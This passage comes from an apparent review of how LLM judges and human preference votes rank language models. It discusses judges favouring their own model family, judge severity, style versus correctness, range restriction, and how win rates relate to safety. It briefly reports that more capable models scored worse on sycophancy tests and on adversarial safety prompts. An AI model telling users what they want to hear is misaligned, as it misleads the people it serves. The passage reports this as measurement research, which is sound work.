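The larger judge was clearly better on LLMBar and on the Arena votes. It did slightly worse on the other two tests, though chance could explain that. Most of the gain on LLMBar came from going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. None of the MiniMax updates changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

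Better judges were also less influenced by presentation. Many of the wrong answers in LLMBar look more attractive than the right ones, and Qwen3-1.7B did no better than chance on these comparisons. It changed 32% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax judges. The measured bias toward answers with meaningless padding fell from 0.55 to about 0.13. This fits the premise that judges rely on appearance when they can't check the substance, but the evidence comes from eight judges in two families on a single test.

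Asking a weak judge several times doesn't make up for its lack of ability. A majority vote of five runs of Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it made almost the same mistakes every time. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

An average across tasks can hide these differences. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open model, compares cheaper alternatives to a Qwen3 judge with 235 billion parameters. A newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters had nearly the same average on the RewardBench 2 test, 76.5% against 76.1%. But it was 11 points better on questions with several equally good answers and 6 points worse at noticing whether an answer stayed on topic. Another newer Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters, scored only 44% on the questions with several good answers, compared with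 76% for the Qwen3 judge.

If small models go off topic more often than large ones, switching to the 27-billion-parameter judge could help the small models, even though the two judges look interchangeable on average.

### Judges that favour their own family

To estimate how much GPT-4 favours its own company's models, Katoch and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + position effect + (judge's preference for A − judge's preference for B)

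They also include a term for length. On MT-Bench, an answer one standard deviation longer had an advantage of 0.163 in log-odds (95% interval 0.058 to 0.268), so if two models were otherwise equal, the longer answer would win 54% of the time.

Their results on position and family are less convincing. They estimate a position effect of −0.165 and conclude that judges favour the second answer, but the interval they print, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. The interval also isn't centred on the estimate, but it would be if the upper limit were −0.076, so a minus sign may be missing.

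The family preference of 0.411 has no interval. As noted earlier, it also comes from a single judge, and the correction moves the affiliated models' ratings the wrong way. Either the sign or the figure caption that reports the correction is wrong, or the adjustments for length and position more than offset the difference.

Judges from two companies would provide better evidence. Suppose an OpenAI judge prefers an OpenAI model to an Anthropic model 60% of the time, and an Anthropic judge splits the same comparisons evenly. Comparing the two judges cancels out the models' real strengths and leaves a difference of about 0.41 in log-odds. Family preference could explain this difference, although the judges might just apply different criteria. The comparison also can't show whether the OpenAI judge favours OpenAI, the Anthropic judge favours Anthropic, or both.

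A judge's preference for models from its own family can look like an effect of size if the families aren't evenly spread across sizes. If the judge and most of the small models in a study are Qwen models, the small models as a group could gain votes because of their family. Each size band should therefore contain the same families, or at least the same share of models related to the judge.

### Strict and lenient judges

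Psychologists have a standard way to deal with examiners who mark more strictly than others. The *many-facet Rasch model* separates an examiner's *severity* from the quality of the work:

log-odds of the next score up = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold

Each threshold measures how hard it is to move from one score to the next, such as from 3 to 4. Cong and colleagues used this model for their ratings of news summaries, fitting it separately to the ratings from people and from language models. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0 and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.5. When choosing between those two scores, a judge with a severity of 0 gives the 4 about 62% of the time, compared with about 43% for a judge with a severity of 0.8.

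Model judges can differ greatly in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 judges mark the same essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. On another set of essays, the spread between judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

Pairwise voting removes this problem, because a strict judge is equally strict with both answers:

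(θᵢ − severity) − (θⱼ − severity) = θᵢ − θⱼ

A judge's severity cancels out of a pairwise comparison only if it is the same for both candidates. A judge that is 0.3 stricter with small models gives large models a bonus of 0.3, and the basic Rasch model has no term for this bonus. Researchers can add one for each combination of judge and size band, but they can't tell from votes alone which judge is fair.

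A single severity score may describe a judge badly. When Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark science answers against checklists, the model gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing and refused credit for 0.1% of those that were present. It was much too lenient on a few of the 130 checklist lines and accurate on most of the others. Five lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors.

Judges also differ in how readily they call a tie. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning and made a few other changes to the instructions, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Only 5.6% of outcomes changed when this version was repeated, so it was more consistent than the default. But more ties pull win rates toward 50%, which makes the gaps between models look smaller.

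### Tracking models over several years

In a benchmark that runs for years, keeping the same judge and replacing it can both change what the scores mean. If the judge stays the same, the candidate models may become too good for it to check, and later scores may depend more on how their answers look. If the judge is replaced with a better one, a model's score can change even though its answers haven't.

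Running both judges on the same answers from an older model helps to separate the effect of changing the judge from the difference between models. Suppose a 2024 model's answers won 50% of their comparisons with the old judge, and the same answers win 55% with the new one. A 2026 model wins 62% with the new judge. Comparing that 62% with the original 50% would show a rise of 12 percentage points, but 5 of them come from the new judge and only 7 from the newer model.

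One pair of models isn't enough to work out this correction for all models. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge moved the total by only 0.18 points for that pair, but the two judges disagreed on so many prompts that the difference could be much larger for other models. Benchmark maintainers should compare the old and new judges on small and large models, including some that give plain answers and some that give polished ones. If the correction depends on the type of model, no single adjustment will put the old and new scores on the same scale.

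Agreement with human voters is a weak test of a new judge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) points out that researchers often treat human ratings as the standard without showing that the ratings are valid. If voters miss errors, a judge that catches more of them could agree with voters less. In *JudgeProfile*, for example, Kimi-K3 scores higher than Gemma-4-31B on JudgeBench (93.5% to 88.3%) but lower on Arena-Expert, a set of votes on difficult prompts (59.0% to 66.4%). Kimi-K3 may be catching mistakes that the voters missed, or its preferences may simply differ from theirs.

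Pairs with a known error are a better test, as long as the errors come from current models. A benchmark could add new pairs each year and report how often its judge picks the correct answer, with separate figures for small and large candidates. If accuracy fell only for the large candidates, that would suggest their scores had started to depend on something other than correctness. The ranking alone might not reveal this, because a judge can make many such mistakes and still put the models in roughly the right order.

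Human votes have the same problem over time, because Arena's voters in 2026 aren't the same people as in 2023 and may expect more from an answer. Keeping some old models in the battles gives a fixed point of comparison, but this corrects for higher expectations only if voters have become equally demanding of every model. If they have grown tired of long, cheerful answers but are no better at spotting errors, the ratings of old models that write that way will fall and those of the other old models will rise, even though the models haven't changed.

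## Whether win rates agree with outside measures of correctness and alignment

If votes reflect correctness, models that win more often should score higher on tests with known answers. Two studies checked this and reached opposite conclusions, partly because one compared similar models and the other compared very different ones.

### The case that style wins

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared how four benchmarks scored eight leading models of the time. Arena and Arena-Hard use preferences, while LiveBench and HELM mostly check answers against known solutions.

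| Benchmarks compared | What they use | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | Both known answers | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Arena | Both preferences | 0.81 |
| HELM and Arena | One of each | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Arena | One of each | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | One of each | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | One of each | 0.40 |

Benchmarks of the same kind agreed with each other much better than benchmarks of different kinds did. With only eight models, though, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.65 runs from about −0.1 to 0.93.

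Feuer and colleagues examined what the judges were rewarding by having them rate Arena-Hard answers on five criteria and then give an overall verdict. Most of the candidates were versions of Llama 3 8B with different further training. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between a model's style score and its overall score was 0.999, compared with 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. One of the 8B models ranked above GPT-4, which they attributed to its long, blandly polite answers.

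The near-perfect match for style is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because of the halo effect described earlier. In a factor analysis of 12,000 ratings by GPT-4o, correctness, completeness and style had almost equal loadings on a single factor (0.81, 0.84 and 0.81). The judge mostly rated an answer high on all three or low on all three, so we can't tell from the ratings which of them determined the verdict.

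Changing the answers is a better test. Feuer and colleagues took the best-scoring 8B model, altered all its answers in one of four ways, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in a sarcastic tone | 96% |

The changes were not the same size, so the results don't show that the judge penalizes sarcasm seven times as heavily as error. To add an error to a long answer about building a chatbot, the researchers changed only one line, so that it recommended formatting the data inconsistently. The sarcastic version mocks the reader throughout. Someone with a serious question might reasonably prefer one bad line to a page of mockery. The compressed answers also lost some content, because the instructions called for removing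 helpful tips and code comments.

A fairer comparison would be between one sarcastic sentence and one error, or between a sarcastic answer and an answer whose main conclusion is wrong. Still, 13% is a small penalty for putting an error in every answer, and it fits the earlier evidence that judges often miss such errors.

Judges didn't reward everything that looked impressive. When Feuer and colleagues added many references to a model's answers, its score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary.

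### What "better aligned" means

Feuer and colleagues also wanted to know whether win rates track alignment, so they combined 19 existing tests, with about 152,000 questions, into a benchmark called SOS-Bench, which scores world knowledge, instruction following and safety separately. They define one model as better aligned than another if it scores higher on all three, which stand for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness respectively.

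Knowledge tests are a poor measure of honesty. A model that admits it doesn't know an answer is being honest but gets no credit on most of these tests, while a model that hides the truth from users could score very well. Feuer and colleagues accept that honesty involves more than knowledge, but argue that a model needs knowledge to tell the truth. Many of the tests in this group actually test maths, coding or reasoning. One of the safety tests, by contrast, rewards models for lacking knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

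The definition also leaves many pairs of models unranked. The table shows results from Feuer and colleagues, who gave three 8B models *preference training*, which uses pairs of answers with the preferred one marked.

| Model's earlier training data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
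| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

No row has all three alignment scores moving in the same direction, so we can't use the definition to tell whether any of these models became better or worse aligned. The table is good evidence for the narrower claim that preference training raised Arena-Hard scores by more than it raised instruction-following scores, and that knowledge scores fell every time.

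### The case that correct answers win

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested models on five benchmarks with known answers, removing the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write their own answers. A judge model saw pairs of answers, without the solution, and chose the one it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy. The table gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings for four of the five judges.

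| Benchmark | Models ranked | gpt-oss-20b | o3 | Phi-4 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 12 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 13 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

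With OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b as judge, Spearman's rank correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, was above 0.9 on every benchmark except SimpleQA. On the other four benchmarks, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

The SimpleQA result is more surprising, because the judge put 80% of the pairs in the right order even though it could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself, fewer than any model it was ranking. When it marked each answer right or wrong instead of comparing answers, it ordered only 62% of the pairs correctly. A judge can rank models without knowing the answers if it picks the better answer slightly more often than the worse one. Over thousands of comparisons its mistakes will mostly cancel, provided that they don't favour particular models.

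Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B were less successful. They also answered few SimpleQA questions correctly (4.5% and 9.6%), but they put only 58% and 62% of pairs in the right order, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Remeli and Hardt point out that comparing answers still worked better than marking them for three of the four weak judges. Comparison is therefore the safer method, though weak judges can still be unreliable when they use it.

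They also adjusted for length and formatting, as Arena does, and for judges favouring models from their own company, but the rankings hardly changed. In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the verdict. A ranking based only on those comparisons still had an average tau of 0.68 with accuracy, compared with 0.80 for all comparisons. This suggests that judges tended to prefer answers from more accurate models even when those answers were no more correct.

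### Answers that don't stop

Part of the explanation is what Remeli and Hardt call *echo*. Some models keep writing after their final answer, repeating the last sentence or inventing and answering new questions. Echo appeared in 65% of answers on BIG-Bench Hard, and less accurate models did it more.

To test whether echo affects verdicts, researchers took pairs of answers with no echo and added it to one answer in each pair by repeating the question and answer three times. The judge was o3.

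| Pairs where both answers were right or both wrong | How often o3 chose answer A |
|---|---|
| No echo | 65% |
| Echo added to answer A | 29% |
| Echo added to answer B | 81% |

Moving the echo from one answer to the other changed the result by 52 percentage points in the 500 pairs where correctness didn't separate the answers. In the pairs where only one answer was correct, it changed the result by 7 points, which could be chance. There were only 108 of these pairs, and the interval allows for an effect of up to 21 points. The effect was still clearly much smaller than in the other pairs, so o3 seems to have judged by correctness when it could and by tidiness otherwise.

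Echo may be the closest thing to a real example of one judge's votes reflecting different qualities at different model sizes. It appeared in 97.8% of answers from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B and in none from GPT-4o. Under the same judging rule, echo could decide many votes among models that echo often but not always, but it can't decide many among models that rarely echo. However, these two models are the extremes of 13, and Remeli and Hardt's pool included some models that had only learned to continue text, a tendency that could explain echo as well as size does.

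Whether echo is style or substance is also debatable. Repeating an answer adds no new claims, so it is style by the earlier definition, but most people would call it a fault.

### The effect of comparing similar models

The models in the two studies differed greatly in how much they varied. Feuer and colleagues' correlations between benchmarks came from eight top models. Remeli and Hardt's pool ran from models with about a billion parameters or fewer to Claude Opus 4, and they removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. (Putting most of the removed models back on GSM8K lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82.)

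Range restriction could therefore account for much of the disagreement. If r is the correlation in a varied group, and u is the spread of ability in a narrower group as a fraction of the spread in the varied one, the correlation in the narrower group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With o3 as judge, Remeli and Hardt's Bradley-Terry strengths had an average correlation of 0.93 with accuracy. If the spread of ability shrank to a fifth,

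r′ = (0.93 × 0.2) / √(1 − 0.865 + 0.035) ≈ 0.45

That is within the range Feuer and colleagues found, although the judge has not changed. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter at every level of ability.

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) allows a more direct check. It reports correlations of 0.91 with Arena and 0.88 with Arena-Hard across all the models each pair of benchmarks had in common, whereas Feuer and colleagues reported 0.65 and 0.51 for the same pairs. The formula would reduce the higher correlations to the lower ones if the spread among the eight top models were 39% and 32%, respectively, of the spread in the larger groups. That is plausible, because White and colleagues tested models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and the best 15 were within 15 points of each other.

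But range restriction can't be the whole explanation, because LiveBench and HELM still had a correlation of 0.94 among those eight top models. A narrow range weakens a correlation only if the two measures differ, and apparently these two hardly do. Preferences and accuracy differ more, and the difference shows up when the models compared are close in ability.

Other small groups of models show the same pattern. In *Auto-Arena* (2024), nine models' Arena ratings correlated at 0.82 to 0.86 with three benchmarks that use model judges, but at only 0.56 with the knowledge test MMLU and 0.37 with GPQA. *WildBench* (2024) found that its model judge's scores matched human votes closely even among the top six models, so human and model preferences seem to agree even within a narrow group.

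*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effects of changes in companies. Among 11 models, the model with the higher Arena rating predicted better in 60% of pairs. Ranking models by price did slightly better, at 67%. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from the 50% expected by chance, and the Arena comparison wasn't part of the original plan.

### Other explanations

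The two studies differ in several other ways that could also explain their results.

Remeli and Hardt took the votes and the accuracy scores from the same questions, whereas Arena and LiveBench use different ones. Arena's users ask for cover letters and travel plans, for example, while LiveBench includes competition maths. A model that is better at writing than at maths would therefore rank higher on Arena than on LiveBench even if every voter judged perfectly. To separate this effect from voter bias, someone would have to check the answers that people voted on.

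Another difference is that Remeli and Hardt's judges had to say which answer was more likely to be correct, whereas Arena's voters choose the answer they prefer. A judge that is good at spotting the right answer might still give correctness little weight when asked for a general preference. Remeli and Hardt say that their results may not extend to open-ended questions.

The choice of judge also matters, as the results for Phi-4 show. *Reliability without Validity* found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges at matching human preferences on MT-Bench, but 19th at picking correct answers on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 ranked 16th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench.

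The last explanation is that some models had training that helps them win votes. When Feuer and colleagues applied five methods of preference training to the UltraChat model, its Arena-Hard score rose from 4.4 to between 10.6 and 15.7. (The earlier table gives its starting score as 9.2, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Its knowledge score went from 23.2 to between 21.3 and 23.6. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models tuned to win comparisons, so their results can't rule out this problem.

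Tuning could affect small and large models differently. Feuer and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Anthropic researchers that found a similar loss of knowledge only in small models. If that is still true, preference training would weaken the link between win rates and knowledge more among small models than among large ones. Feuer and colleagues didn't test larger models.

### What a high correlation can hide

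Even a correlation close to 1 across all model sizes wouldn't show that votes measure the same thing in small and large models. The table gives the strengths that four invented small models and four invented large ones would get in three situations.

| Model | Accuracy | Strength with a fair judge | Strength if large models get a bonus of 0.8 | Strength if votes ignore accuracy within each band |
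|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small A | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Small B | 30% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Small C | 40% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Small D | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Large E | 50% | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Large F | 60% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Large G | 70% | 3.5 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Large H | 80% | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| **Correlation with accuracy** | | **1.00** | **0.98** | **0.79** |

D and E are equally accurate, so a fair judge would split their battles evenly. With the bonus, E wins 69% of them, which violates scalar invariance if the votes are meant to measure accuracy. But the correlation only falls to 0.98, and no model ranks below a less accurate one. Calculating the correlation separately in each band wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it is exactly 1 in both.

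In the last column, the correlation between win rate and accuracy is zero within each size band, so votes can't be used to identify the more accurate of two small models or two large ones. The correlation across all the models is still 0.79, but only because the large models are more accurate and win more.

The two problems need different checks. The first, a uniform bonus for one band, shows up when a researcher plots strength against accuracy and the two bands fall on different lines. Here the large models' line is 0.8 higher. The votes alone can't reveal such a bonus, so this check needs accuracy to be measured separately from them. Correlations within each band would expose the second problem.

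Remeli and Hardt's data would suit both checks. They ranked 27 models on GSM8K, and up to 41 with the looser filter, and published their code. Someone could add the parameter counts of the open models, fit a line for each size band, and test whether the lines differ. Unless the bands overlapped in accuracy, this would reveal little about equally good models.

### Agreement within one size

No published study appears to report the correlation between win rates and accuracy separately for small and large models. The closest evidence is Feuer and colleagues' table of preference training, because all six of its models have 8 billion parameters. Three were scored before preference training and three after. Across the six, the Arena-Hard score correlates with knowledge at −0.62, instruction following at −0.58 and safety at −0.18.

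Among the six models at this size, those with higher win rates tended to have less knowledge, but six models are far too few to be sure, and the 95% interval for the first figure runs from about −0.95 to 0.39. The set is also unusual because half the models had just had training that raises win rates, and all six started from the same base model, so they had less reason to differ in knowledge than 8B models from different companies would. There is no matching set of large models to compare them with.

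### Safety and honesty

Accuracy is the easiest outside measure to check, but many people want win rates to reflect safety and honesty as well.

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) is unusual because it includes human votes on one model family at several sizes. More than 2,000 paid annotators compared GPT-3.5 with Llama 2 chat models of 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on about 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. For most kinds of request, the models people preferred also did better on 160 standard benchmarks.

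The relationship reversed for safety prompts and for prompts meant to provoke dishonest or harmful answers. On these, models with better benchmark scores, generally the larger ones, tended to do worse with the annotators. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead astray, or that the benchmarks may be flawed.

This resembles a test described earlier, of whether the gap between small and large models depends on the kind of prompt. It seems to here, so a single score would hide something important about these models. The larger models may really have behaved worse, so the result doesn't show that the annotators were biased. With only four models, two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 24 chance of being exact opposites, so some reversals are bound to occur by chance across 160 benchmarks and dozens of kinds of request.

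Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied a wider range of chat models, up to 26, and asked whether preference scores measure anything separate from general ability. They combined a dozen ability tests into one score for each model. Arena ratings correlated at 0.62 with both that score and training compute. MT-Bench scores correlated at 0.79 with the ability score and 0.80 with training compute. Ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so preference scores behaved much like another ability test. A developer could therefore raise them just by training a bigger model.

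Ren and colleagues found, however, that more capable models tended to do worse on two safety measures, a test of *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) and the test that penalises knowledge useful for weapons. A leaderboard that mixes small and large models could therefore place models that are less safe on these two measures near the top, even if no voter wanted that.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, is the largest recent study to compare votes with safety ratings. It collected 26,804 votes on 13 models from more than 736 clinicians. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 for accuracy and harmlessness, and 5,168 comparisons had all the data needed for a detailed analysis.

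| How the clinician rated the preferred answer | Accuracy | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the other answer | 61.0% | 54.0% |
| The same | 36.9% | 42.0% |
| Worse | 2.1% | 4.0% |

In Elhassan and colleagues' study, when clinicians rated one answer as more accurate, they preferred it 97% of the time, and when they rated one as less harmful, 93% of the time. This agreement is strong, though the same person gave the vote and the ratings, so a halo effect may have inflated it. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, because 39% of the preferred answers were no more accurate than the other answer and 46% were no safer, but in most of those cases the two answers were rated equal.

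They also report that "surface" features (length, clarity and completeness) explained the votes slightly better than safety features (accuracy and harmlessness). On a measure of fit where 0 means no better than chance, a model using only the surface features scored 0.59 and one using only the safety features scored 0.55. Completeness is at least partly a matter of substance, so these figures don't show that style outweighed safety.

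The results for whole models are more concerning. Clinicians' favourite model, gpt-oss-120b, received failing harmlessness ratings 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the 12 models in the paper's main table, a model's strength is almost unrelated to its harmlessness failure rate (a correlation of −0.06), although one of the paper's charts gives −0.61. But the models weren't all tested on the same cases. Some were given heart traces, which nearly every model misread, so their failure rates reflect the cases as much as the models.

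The rank correlation between a model's strength and its accuracy rating was 0.62 among shorter answers but only 0.01 among longer ones. If large models write longer answers, votes might track accuracy less well for them than for small models. But harder cases probably also lead to longer answers, and most of the models' sizes are undisclosed, so this study doesn't show whether model size or case difficulty explains the weaker correlation.
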